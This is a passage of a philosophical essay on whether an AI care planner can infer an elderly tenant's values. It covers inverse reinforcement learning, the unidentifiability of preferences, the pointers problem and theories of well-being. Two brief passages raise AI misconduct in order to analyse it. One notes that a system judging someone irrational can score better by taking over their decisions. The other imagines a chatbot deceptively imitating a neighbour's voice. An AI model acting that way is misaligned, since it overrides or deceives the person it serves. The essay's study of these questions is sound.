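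Morales-Carbonell allows one exception. A council officer who spends an afternoon imagining the tenant's life might find herself wanting to stay in the house, without having reasoned her way to this desire from the structure of the situation. The desire would be real, but it would not lead her to act because the beliefs that went with it were imaginary. He thinks that wanting what others want in this way is valuable, but doubts that we need it to understand them.

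His reply supports mental-state models more than physical ones. All three of his methods for judging what Sven could want involve ascribing desires, and a physical model has no variable for those. Grimm's demand seems too strict for much practical advice. If the planner correctly represented that the tenant wanted to stay, what she would give up to do so and what would change her mind, it could advise her well without seeing the appeal of staying. Seeing the appeal would help more if she could not say what she wanted, because it would suggest possible desires to consider.

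### Polanyi and Dreyfus

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up the idea of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell." We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Stating the rule may not help either, as Polanyi showed with the example of cycling. Cyclists who start to tip over steer towards the side they are falling to, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn they need is proportional to

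1 / v²

where v is their speed. At half the speed, they have to turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it keeps nobody upright.

Values can be tacit too. The tenant finds it undignified when a carer lets herself in with the spare key, but not when her neighbour walks in without knocking. She accepts a handrail in the bathroom but not by the front door. If asked, she might not be able to state a rule behind these judgments.

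However, a machine can learn a rule that people cannot state. Computers learned to recognise faces from huge numbers of photographs, without anyone having to tell them how people do it. The tenant is harder to learn from because she provides so few examples.

Hubert Dreyfus raised another difficulty in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, past races and jockey. But the result may depend on the horse's allergy to a weed near the track or the jockey's quarrel with the owner, and no list drawn up in advance will cover every fact that might matter. A programmer can add rules for when each fact is relevant, but the program will then need further rules for when to apply those. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, which make some things in a situation matter to them from the start.

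Dreyfus originally criticised programs that followed explicit rules. Modern systems learn from data which facts help them predict, so nobody has to list the facts that matter. Dreyfus later replied that a learning system still has to generalise from its examples, and will generalise as people do only if it treats the same things as similar. He thought this depended on having needs and a body like ours. His reply is weaker for a system that can learn from a vast number of human examples, but it still has force when examples are few.

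### McDowell's outsider

Words like "cruel", "courageous" and "dignified" express *thick concepts*, which seem to describe and evaluate at the same time. In 1981, John McDowell argued that someone who attended only to the description might be unable to master them. He was attacking *non-cognitivism*, the view that value judgements express attitudes and do not report facts about value. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, sets out his case in numbered premises, and the part that concerns outsiders comes to this:

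1. If a value word picks out a kind of thing that one can recognise in value-free terms, then an outsider could learn to apply the word to new cases without even trying to make sense of why the insiders care.
2. For at least some value words, such an outsider could not do this, even in principle.
3. So at least some value words do not pick out a kind of thing that one can recognise in value-free terms.

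Philosophers call words of this sort *shapeless*. According to McDowell, an outsider who makes no attempt to understand a community's admiration for, say, courage will fail to master the word, though he could master it without sharing the admiration. A care planner with a purely physical model would be in much the same position as that outsider.

The second premise is the contentious one, and philosophers mostly defend it with examples. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, such as kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite somebody to a party. These have little in common on the surface, and a spinal tap hurts more than some of them but isn't cruel. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* considers defining courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict.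 This definition would count a man who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace as courageous. We could require the determination to be appropriate, but "appropriate" is itself a value word.

Other value words look much easier for an outsider to apply. Allan Gibbard invented a tribe, the Kumi, who use "gopa" for the killing of an outsider in the face of danger, and who glory in such acts. An anthropologist could apply the word perfectly while being appalled by the killings. Simon Blackburn thinks that the things people call "cruel" or "courageous" also share recognisable descriptive features, but that the things they call "funny" or "gross" do not.

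R. M. Hare went further and argued that an outsider can learn how any value word is used. He said that a person who doesn't care about kindness can see which qualities other people call kind, and can predict that they will use the word for somebody with slightly different qualities. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes these are plain descriptive qualities, which is what McDowell denies. Blomberg thinks the two sides have reached a stand-off between intuitions, but that the burden of proof falls on Hare because he makes a claim about every value word, while McDowell needs only one exception.

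McDowell's argument is weaker than its influence suggests. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that value words are shapeless. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, they may be. He also argues that the examples show nothing special about value. It may be just as impossible to say what all painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, and philosophers have notorious trouble defining even "horse". Image classifiers still recognise horses, so the lack of a definition is no reason to think a machine could not learn "cruel".

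### The pattern reply

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, stress how closely our moral verdicts follow the plain facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life, and change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we change them back. Applied to "cruel", their argument against shapelessness runs roughly as follows:

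1. People learn the word from a finite number of examples and then largely agree about new ones.
2. They could not do this unless cruel acts had something in common for them to pick up.
3. Two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some plain, value-free respect.
4. So there is a pattern in the plain features of cruel acts, even if nobody can put it into words.

If they are right, it is tempting to add that anything that can learn patterns can learn this one.

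The third premise, which philosophers call *supervenience*, implies less than it seems to. Suppose we describe acts by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody gets hurt and whether they agreed to it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways (a 309-digit number) to sort them into cruel and not cruel. Supervenience guarantees only that one of these sortings is correct, if we have included enough features. Nearly all of them are patternless in Dennett's sense, because no description of them is much shorter than a complete list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that both sides generally refuse to count such lists as moral principles.

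Suppose a learner has heard the verdicts on twenty of these descriptions. That rules out all but about one in a million of the sortings, yet exactly half of those left would call the next new case cruel. To do better than guess, the learner must start with some idea of which sortings are likely. Children learn "cruel" from a modest number of examples, so they must have such an idea. A child who has felt left out will readily group the missing invitation with the teasing, while a machine that goes by outward similarity may group it with other unsent letters.

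A pattern can exist without every pattern-learner being able to learn it. With enough examples, a machine may well learn even a pattern it was not predisposed to find. The reply that a machine can learn the pattern is therefore quite convincing for a word like "cruel", which millions of people use, and less so for what one tenant means by "undignified", for which there are far fewer examples.

McDowell's defenders have replied. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2013) examines a further argument from Jackson and his colleagues, that words apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu does not find it compelling, and thinks there is some good reason to believe that moral words are shapeless. According to Blomberg, Jonathan Dancy appeals to neural networks to argue that a natural creature could learn to apply a word even if it is shapeless. This helps explain how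 people learn to apply such words, but it also removes the main reason for thinking that a machine could not.

A learner might also look for the pattern in people instead of acts. Cruel acts are roughly those that make people with a certain upbringing recoil, so the learner could predict the insiders' verdicts by modelling the insiders. But it would then have begun to represent what they care about. That is close to trying to make sense of them, which McDowell's outsider never did.

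### Language models and unfamiliar cases

Language models apply value words fluently, and researchers have tested how well they do so in unfamiliar cases. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios very closely matched people's average ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. But the scenarios came from earlier studies, so the model might have seen some of them in training.

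In 2025, Sarah Schröder and colleagues made the test harder by slightly rewording some scenarios so that their meaning changed a lot. In one pair, somebody cuts off a local elder's beard either to shame him or to shave him. People's ratings changed much more than the models' did. A camera might record almost the same movements in both cases, so McDowell would expect an outsider to miss this kind of difference. The scenarios stated the purpose in words, but the models still gave it too little weight.

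In the same year, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested on moral dilemmas leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse the models' advice.

In 2022, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether reasoning about a rule's purpose would help a language model predict when people find it acceptable to break the rule. In one case, a summer camp has banned big splashing jumps into the pool because the water ruins the paintings in the art tent next to it. A bee attacks a child, who jumps in with a splash. The researchers had the model work through questions about the purpose of the rule and who would be better or worse off before it predicted whether people would find the jump acceptable. It scored about six points higher on a standard measure of accuracy than the best of seven existing models.

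Newer models may well do better on all these tests, but even perfect scores would not show that Hare was right about outsiders, because language models learn from what insiders have written. To test his claim, researchers would have to train a system on plain records of what people did and the sounds onlookers made, then see whether it could predict when onlookers would make the sound "cruel" about a new sort of act. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument suggests that it could, given enough records.

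### Using a value word, seeing its point and sharing the value

A system could apply "undignified" exactly as the tenant does without understanding why she cares, and it could understand why she cares without caring itself. The arguments about outsiders are easier to assess if we distinguish between using the word as she does, understanding her concern, and sharing it.

Correct use is the easiest to test, since we can compare the system's verdicts on new cases with the tenant's. But Väyrynen points out that even people who have mastered a value word can be wrong about what it applies to. The tenant may call a walking stick undignified, then notice that it lets her go to the shops alone and decide that the real indignity was being escorted. A system that had learned only her usage would also have learned her mistake.

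A system that understood the reason for her refusals could have suggested to her that perhaps she minds looking like somebody who needs looking after. That would explain why she objects to the carer's key but not to the neighbour's visits, and to a handrail only where it is visible from the street. It would also suggest that the carer could ring the bell and wait. An unlabelled pattern in her past refusals might predict the next one without suggesting this explanation or remedy.

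Bernard Williams held that an observer can anticipate how people will use a value word without sharing their values, but has to grasp the point of the word in imagination. Blomberg finds it unclear how this differs from accepting the value. One plausible difference is what moves the observer to act. A council officer who shares the tenant's value will mind if a carer walks in on the officer's own mother. An officer who only sees the point can say what would offend the tenant and what would put it right, but may feel nothing about either. If so, a system might need only a model of mental states to see the point. Someone who agrees with Grimm will object that the system also has to see independence as worth wanting.

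Giving the tenant good advice does not seem to require sharing her values. The planner can tell the carer to ring the bell without any pride of its own. An adviser as proud as the tenant might give too little weight to her two chest infections.

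## Inferring what people value from what they do

To give the tenant's wants their due weight, the council's system has to find out what they are, and it has little evidence besides her refusals. Suppose it could always predict what she would do next, including the excuse she would give on Tuesday and how wide she would open the kitchen window. A detailed enough physical model could do this without any variable for what she wants. Could anyone then work out her values from the predictions?

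Many economists and AI researchers rely on some version of the idea that a long enough record of people's choices should show what they want, since people tend to choose what they want.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a system learns by trial and error to get a high total score. Chess is easy to score, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Scrambling an egg is hard to score, and looking after an old woman is harder. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with a record of what somebody did and looks for a reward function that would make those actions good choices.

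*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work together with a very similar tradition in economics. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

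Most methods allow for some randomness. A common assumption, known as *noisy rationality*, is that people choose an action more often the more it is worth to them:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards. If the tenant opens her window on three evenings out of four, she opens it three times as often as she leaves it shut, so opening it must be worth ln 3 (about 1.1) points more to her than leaving it shut.

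Even a perfect record fits many reward functions. Suppose she takes the number 4 bus to the market every Thursday. Perhaps the market is worth 10 points to her and the ride nothing. But we can pick any function h that assigns a number to each situation and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(next situation) − h(s)

without changing what she does. (This leaves out the discount that these models apply to later rewards.) Let h be 10 at the market and 0 everywhere else. The ride is now worth 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 points and the market 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The outing is still worth 10 points, so she still goes. The two versions come apart only when something changes. If the bus company rerouted the number 4 to the hospital, a woman who liked the market would stay at home, and a woman who liked the ride would get on as usual.

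One remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. The constant doesn't affect any choice.

Such results assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but people make the same mistakes repeatedly. If the tenant misses nine out of ten clinic appointments, the formula implies that staying away is worth 2.2 points more to her than going, though she may badly want to go and keep forgetting.

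### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people choose well. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a *planner* p, which represents whatever turns her wants into actions, including her good sense, her habits and her biases. (This planner is in the tenant's head and has nothing to do with the council's care planner.) Her *policy* π specifies what she would do in every situation, and a pair (p, R) fits her if

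p(R) = π

Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So even a system that already knows what the tenant would do in every situation cannot rule out any possible R, and watching her for longer would not help. It is like being told that two numbers add up to 12 and having to name the first.

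Three pairs fit any policy whatsoever, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them *degenerate*. To write them down, let H be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Let G be the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Let E be the reward function that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. A minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats every reward as its opposite. The pairs are

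- (H, 0): she wants nothing and simply does what she does.
- (G, E): at every moment, she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
- (−G, −E): she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most.

We can build similar readings of the tenant's refusals. Score living in the house as 1 and living in the flat as −1, or the other way round:

| What she wants | How she decides | What would serve her |
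|---|---|---|
| To stay (house 1, flat −1) | Picks the higher score | Drying out the house |
| Nothing (house 0, flat 0) | Refuses out of habit | Either home |
| To leave (house −1, flat 1) | Picks the lower score | Moving to the flat |

All three readings predict that she will refuse every flat, by telephone or by letter, but she would need different help under each. The last reading sounds absurd, but milder versions of it are fairly common. For example, she might long to get out of the damp but find the decision so frightening that she always puts it off.

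Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which two exactly opposite goals are about equally believable. Alice, playing against Bob, has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so both players show their cards and the better hand wins. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Calling is a sensible way to pursue either goal, given the belief that goes with it.

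### How badly a system could go wrong

Suppose the system has to act without knowing which reward function is right. The *regret* of what it does is the total reward it could have achieved minus the total it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy π that the system follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

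There is always some reward function for which the system's policy is at least half as bad as the worst policy it could have followed.

The tenant's case shows where the half comes from. If she wants to stay and the system moves her, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, so the regret is 2. If she wants to leave and the system keeps her in the house, the regret is also 2. No policy has a better worst case than tossing a coin, which gives an average score of 0 and a regret of 1 whichever she wants.

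The bound concerns the worst reward function and doesn't account for how likely that function is. Anyone with good grounds for thinking that few people are perverse can expect to do much better. But the theorem shows that those grounds can't come from the tenant's behaviour alone.

### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists often have to choose between hypotheses that fit all the data. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually pick a simple one. Perhaps the system could do the same and discard the strange readings of the tenant as needlessly complicated.

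Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails. They measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything the tenant does is 10,000 bits long (all the lengths here are invented). Running a planner on a reward function also predicts everything she does if the pair fits her, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. A degenerate pair needs only the predicting program and a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the reward", so it might take 10,020 bits. Degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

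A sensible reading contains more information because it has to specify the tenant's biases, which determine how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's wants and errors has to include details like that. If they take another 300 bits, the sensible reading is 10,300 bits long, and a preference for short programs favors the degenerate readings over it. The opposite reading, in which she wants the reverse and plans in reverse, adds only two minus signs, so the same preference barely favors the sensible reading over its opposite.

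The idea still fails if a program's running time counts as well as its length, or if the planner or the reward function must be simple. The first degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two have very simple planners.

The claim about the extra 300 bits is the less secure part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by examples. One reason to doubt it is Dennett's argument that treating people as having wants is often the shortest way to predict them. If so, the shortest program for the tenant may already compute what she wants and how to get it, and we could find her wants by looking inside the program instead of labelling all of it "habit".

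Armstrong and Mindermann also consider what we could learn by reading Alice's algorithm. If it estimated her chances from the cards and called when she was likely to win, we would conclude that she wanted money. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning, which is the symbol grounding problem again. The point about the minus signs is more secure, because simplicity gives no reason to prefer the sensible reading to its opposite.

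### Valuing things in one's own model of the world

Those difficulties come from not knowing how irrational a person is. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), describes a difficulty that would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational.

People value the actual state of things and not just their impressions of it. The tenant wants her neighbour to be well, not merely to look well at the door. But she can't observe directly whether her neighbour is well. She infers it from a smile or a tone of voice, so it is a latent variable in her model of the world. Trees and cars are latent variables too, since all that reaches anyone's eyes is light. In Wentworth's idealised picture, a person chooses the action a that maximises

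E[u(Z) | a]

where Z stands for latent variables in that person's own model, u says how much she values each state they could be in, and E is her expectation according to that model.

Her choices therefore depend on her estimates. Suppose she refuses the flat because she wrongly thinks it is noisy. Noise is a variable in her model and could be one in the system's too, so the system can easily correct her estimate while keeping the value she places on quiet.

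A person's concern for strangers is harder to infer from her behaviour. She may hope that a girl who went missing years ago has had a happy life, but she will never find out and can do nothing to affect it, so she would make the same choices if she did not care. Her concern still matters when a system acting for her can affect people she will never meet. If it found her a better flat at another family's expense, she might be horrified, and the system could not have predicted this from her past behaviour.

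Wentworth also asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose the tenant believes her late husband is still in the house and does not want to leave him alone there. She wants him to actually have company, and just believing that he did would not be enough for her. But a good physical model does not include his ghost.

If the system plans with her model of the world, it will make bad predictions, because her model includes a ghost in the front room and may leave out what mould does to lungs. If it plans with a better model, the things she values may have no counterpart in it, leaving her values with nothing to apply to. Wentworth says that asking whether such values are satisfied outside the model that defines them is a "type error", a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

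A sympathetic neighbour might reasonably guess that the tenant really cares about keeping a promise, or feeling less alone. Either guess replaces her value with a different one, and the physical facts about the house don't determine which replacement is right.

### The assumptions people share

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people routinely judge what others want and often agree. The neighbour, for example, has never wondered whether the tenant secretly wants to be moved. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

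With such assumptions built in, the system could rule out the stranger readings in the table. A physical model has none, so its designers would have to supply them, which would start to turn it into a mental-state model. They would also have to decide whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Other psychologists found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A council officer might assume that anyone who turns down a dry flat at 79 must be confused, while the neighbour assumes that she is being loyal. Each could explain every refusal that way, so no refusal would give either of them a reason to reconsider.

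Suppose the council phoned the tenant every day until she gave in. She may be as rational as ever and now want the flat, or the calls may have overridden what she wants. Both readings fit everything she does, but a lot can depend on which one the system adopts. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system that regards someone as irrational can often score better by taking over their decisions, even when it is right about what they want.

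### Other sources of evidence, and what they cost

We can also use what she says as evidence of what she values, but only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say. Her words are part of her behaviour too, and a perverse planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants. This is one of the mildest normative assumptions we could make, and it lets us infer a lot from her words. However, people's answers about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

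People can also judge only what they notice or are shown. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. One world contains a genocide, but few of the pictures show it. She ranks a world low when she sees mass graves on the news but misses killings that aren't shown, so the AI learns that she wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead would require her to foresee their effects, and some actions might not fit her understanding of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of someone from a premodern society, who would struggle with the idea of genetic engineering.

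The tenant's house also contains evidence of what she values. A camera could record that her armchair faces the street instead of the television, and that a second cup hangs by the kettle. Such arrangements result from many small choices over the years, so they may be a better guide than one flustered telephone call. They also show what she has taken care not to disturb, which a record of her actions might miss. But they are still traces of behaviour, and they fit many explanations, so the chair may face the street because her hip makes it too hard for her to move it.

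Another reply addresses the pointers problem. Wentworth thinks at least some variables in people's models correspond to real patterns. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that trees resemble one another and that studying one tells you about the rest. Researchers call concepts like "tree" *natural abstractions*, and they hope any good enough learner will arrive at many of the same ones. The idea resembles Lewis's claim that some relations are more natural than others, but it is easier to test, because we can check whether different systems form the same concepts.

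If the hope is justified, a model trained on physical data might already contain concepts of many things people value. This seems likely for trees and quite likely for pain, but less likely for "home" or "dignity", whose boundaries depend more on what people care about than on what helps predict the world. Even a system that had learned the concept of home would lack information about whether the tenant wanted to keep hers.

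Another approach is to infer unknown values from known ones. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about far more than their actions could ever show, so an AI has to work out the rest from a small sample. He argues that this is possible because values have a rational structure, hidden by simple utility functions, in which some values generate others. If the tenant values her independence, she probably also values being able to reach the shops, and therefore the bus. A system that modelled this connection could predict what she would think of a flat beside a bus stop without having seen her choose one.

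This could help a great deal in inferring whether a person cares about strangers, since someone who is consistently kind to people she meets probably also cares about people she hasn't met. But the method needs some known values to start from, and it relies on the assumption that the person's values are consistent. The tenant may value independence and also want her neighbour to check on her every day, and she may never have decided which matters more.

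### Predicting an agent in new circumstances

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an AI agent's behaviour would predict what it does in a new environment if we already knew what it wanted and that it always did its best to get it. They also assume that the agent is competent, meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have observed it.

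They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. We have seen how patients do on each treatment. Then doctors start giving everybody a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one particular level. Which treatment will the AI think is better now? Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that the AI might have learned. The models agree perfectly on everything observed so far, but make these predictions about how many patients will do well:

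| | Observed so far | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. We can't tell from the AI's behaviour which model it has.

But its behaviour does narrow down what the AI might believe. In the data, 40% of patients already have blood pressure at the level the drug produces. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would do at that level. So with the drug, treatment 1 could work for anything from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better. Without the data, the difference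 could have been up to 100 points in either direction.

Watching the agent in more environments can tighten such bounds. But if something has changed and nobody knows how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also ask whether we can tell if an AI considers its decisions fair, meaning that it thinks a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that behaviour can never show that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or even that it comes close to believing they are fair.

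Like the patients whose blood pressure has never been at the new level, the tenant has never lived without her neighbour next door, so her behaviour is little guide to how she would live if the neighbour were gone. Her case is harder than the medical one because her goal is what we are trying to discover, and Bellot and colleagues' main results assume that we can observe how well each outcome suits the agent. Without that assumption, the agent may be pursuing a private goal with an unknown relation to the one we can measure, and we can no longer use its behaviour to narrow down what it might do in new circumstances.

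Research from 2026 has made progress by assuming a little more or aiming for a little less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with several people who all perform a task imperfectly. The researchers set a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, then keep only the reward functions that respect every limit. Suppose staying might be worth up to 10 points more or less to the tenant than moving. If her refusals cost her at most 2 points, staying can be at most 2 points worse than moving, so she can't be desperate to leave. The 2-point limit is a normative assumption, though a modest and explicit one. Adding more people narrows the range only if they all want the same thing, so other tenants' refusals may reveal nothing about what she wants.

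*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers agents who respond to one another. The tenant might be one of them, if she is refusing this flat in the hope of a better offer. The paper shows that recovering the exact reward from a single pair of strategies can be impossible, so its goal is a reward function that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour. That would be enough for a council to predict which offer she would accept, but not to find out what she hoped to gain.

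### What alignment researchers take values to be

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what the field means by "values". They started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central topic, and two readers assessed each one. These were the main findings, with how often the readers agreed on each question:

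| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |

The readers' agreement is weaker after correcting for chance. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.54 for whether a paper treated values as measurable and 0.22 for whether it defined them. The readers agreed only 51% of the time on whether papers treated values as fixed or changing, so the reported figure of 53% for "fixed" is unreliable. The sample also leans towards preferences, because papers that cite work on learning from human feedback are likely to use the same methods. Applying the percentages to the whole field would be risky, but they probably describe its most common approach.

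Smart and colleagues object that this approach borrows an assumption from economics, that each person has stable preferences and acts to satisfy them as fully as possible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption about planners. Some such assumption is unavoidable, and this one gives the most natural reading of the tenant's refusals, that she wants to stay. But it would also imply that she wanted to miss her clinic appointments.

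## What it takes to know someone's interests

Suppose the council's system gets past these difficulties and knows exactly what the tenant wants. Whether it then knows her interests depends on what interests are. Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed use preferences as a stand-in for values, so by their standard knowing what she wants would be enough. Philosophers study interests under the name *well-being*, meaning what is ultimately good for a person. Her chest medicine is good for her only because of what it leads to, so it is not part of her well-being in this sense.

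In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes his scheme as now standard. On *hedonist* theories, what is best for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On *desire* theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On *objective list* theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. A system would have to represent different things to apply each kind of theory.

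### Adding up pleasure and pain

For a hedonist, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience mainly by how intense it is and how long it lasts, so in its simplest form the well-being in a life is

W = sum of (intensity × duration)

with pains counted as negative.

Suppose life in the damp house is worth 2 points a month to the tenant (all these numbers are invented). In the flat she would be miserable for six months, at −4 points a month, and then settle in and feel better than she does now, at 3 points a month. After n months, where n is more than 6, the totals are

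house: 2n

flat: 3(n − 6) − 24 = 3n − 42

The flat becomes the better option after 42 months, so a hedonist adviser would need to know how long she is likely to live. A physical model could estimate that from the condition of her lungs and from her fall.

The points are much harder to get. As with the severity of her hip pain, a physical model could provide them only with a principle that connects brain states to feelings. A mental-state model can estimate them from what she reports. The system would need experience of its own only if reports leave out something that experience could supply.

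How much the system needs to know also depends on what pleasure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't seem to share any one sensation. If a pleasure is just an experience that someone wants to continue, the system needs to know only which experiences the tenant wants to continue. But a hedonist can also hold that pleasures resemble one another as colours do, in which case the system again needs a measure of how they feel.

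John Stuart Mill thought that the value of a pleasure depends on its kind as well as its intensity and duration. By Bentham's calculation, the life of a barely conscious oyster would be worth more than eighty good human years if it lasted long enough. Mill held that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, and that the competent judges are people who have experienced both kinds. A system without pleasures could not be one of these judges, but it could ask them which pleasures are more valuable.

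Robert Nozick's *experience machine* is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most value for the rest of your life, and you would never know you were in it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. A small version of the machine is no longer far-fetched. If the tenant's neighbour moved abroad, the council could have a chatbot telephone her every evening in the neighbour's voice. As long as the tenant never found out, a simple hedonist would have to say that these calls were as good for her as the real ones. Hedonists can reply that people who care about real friendship get more pleasure out of life than people who chase pleasure directly. Hedonism itself would then explain why the trick repels us, and our revulsion may be useful even if the fake calls are no worse for the tenant. Philosophers have not settled this exchange, so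 it is too quick to treat the machine as a refutation.

### Getting what one wants

A desire theorist has a simpler explanation of what is wrong with the chatbot. The tenant wants to talk to her neighbour, and she isn't doing so.

On this kind of theory, the system has to represent what she wants, which takes a mental-state model, and find out whether the world is that way. A physical model may be better than she is at the second task, since it can detect mould that she can't smell. Neither task requires the system to have feelings. Desire theories became dominant with the rise of welfare economics, partly because economists thought they could infer desires from people's choices but could not measure pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how much we have to assume to make that inference.

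It is also unclear which desires count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a series of cases in which one version of the theory fails and a more complicated version replaces it:

- If present desires count, an angry boy who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would be better off pulling the trigger.
- If we add up fulfilled desires over a whole life, we run into a case of Parfit's. A drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, and the supply is free and endless. Someone who took it would have hundreds of extra fulfilled desires a year, which is no reason to start.
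- If we give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, we can explain why it's better not to become an addict. But an orphan whom monks have raised in seclusion may prefer to remain a monk only because he has no idea what it would be like to work as a cook or a gardener.
- So perhaps what counts is what a person would want if they were fully informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

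Each repair requires more of the system. It can observe the tenant's refusals and ask how she ranks whole ways of living, but neither gives it direct evidence of what she would want if she knew more.

The informed version of the desire theory also raises a problem for the council if the tenant doesn't want the flat but would want it if she were informed. According to the encyclopedia entry, giving her the flat would not benefit her on a desire theory, because it would satisfy no desire she has. The council would first have to give her the information she lacks and see whether she comes to want the flat.

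### Health, friendship and the rest of the list

A physical model does best with objective lists, but it can track only some of the items on them. Health is a plausible item that it can track. Friendship is harder because it depends on whether people care about each other. The model could record that two women sit in the same kitchen every evening, but a paid carer and her client might produce the same record. Knowledge requires true belief, so a model without a variable for beliefs can't recognise it. Many philosophers would add autonomy, or running one's own life, which involves having reasons and acting on them.

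A mental-state model could cover all of these without having experience of its own, but somebody still has to write the list. Philosophers can only do this by considered judgement, which hedonists and desire theorists ultimately rely on too. One test, from Aristotle, is that a complete list should describe a life that lacks nothing. If we can think of something that would make the life better, it belongs on the list.

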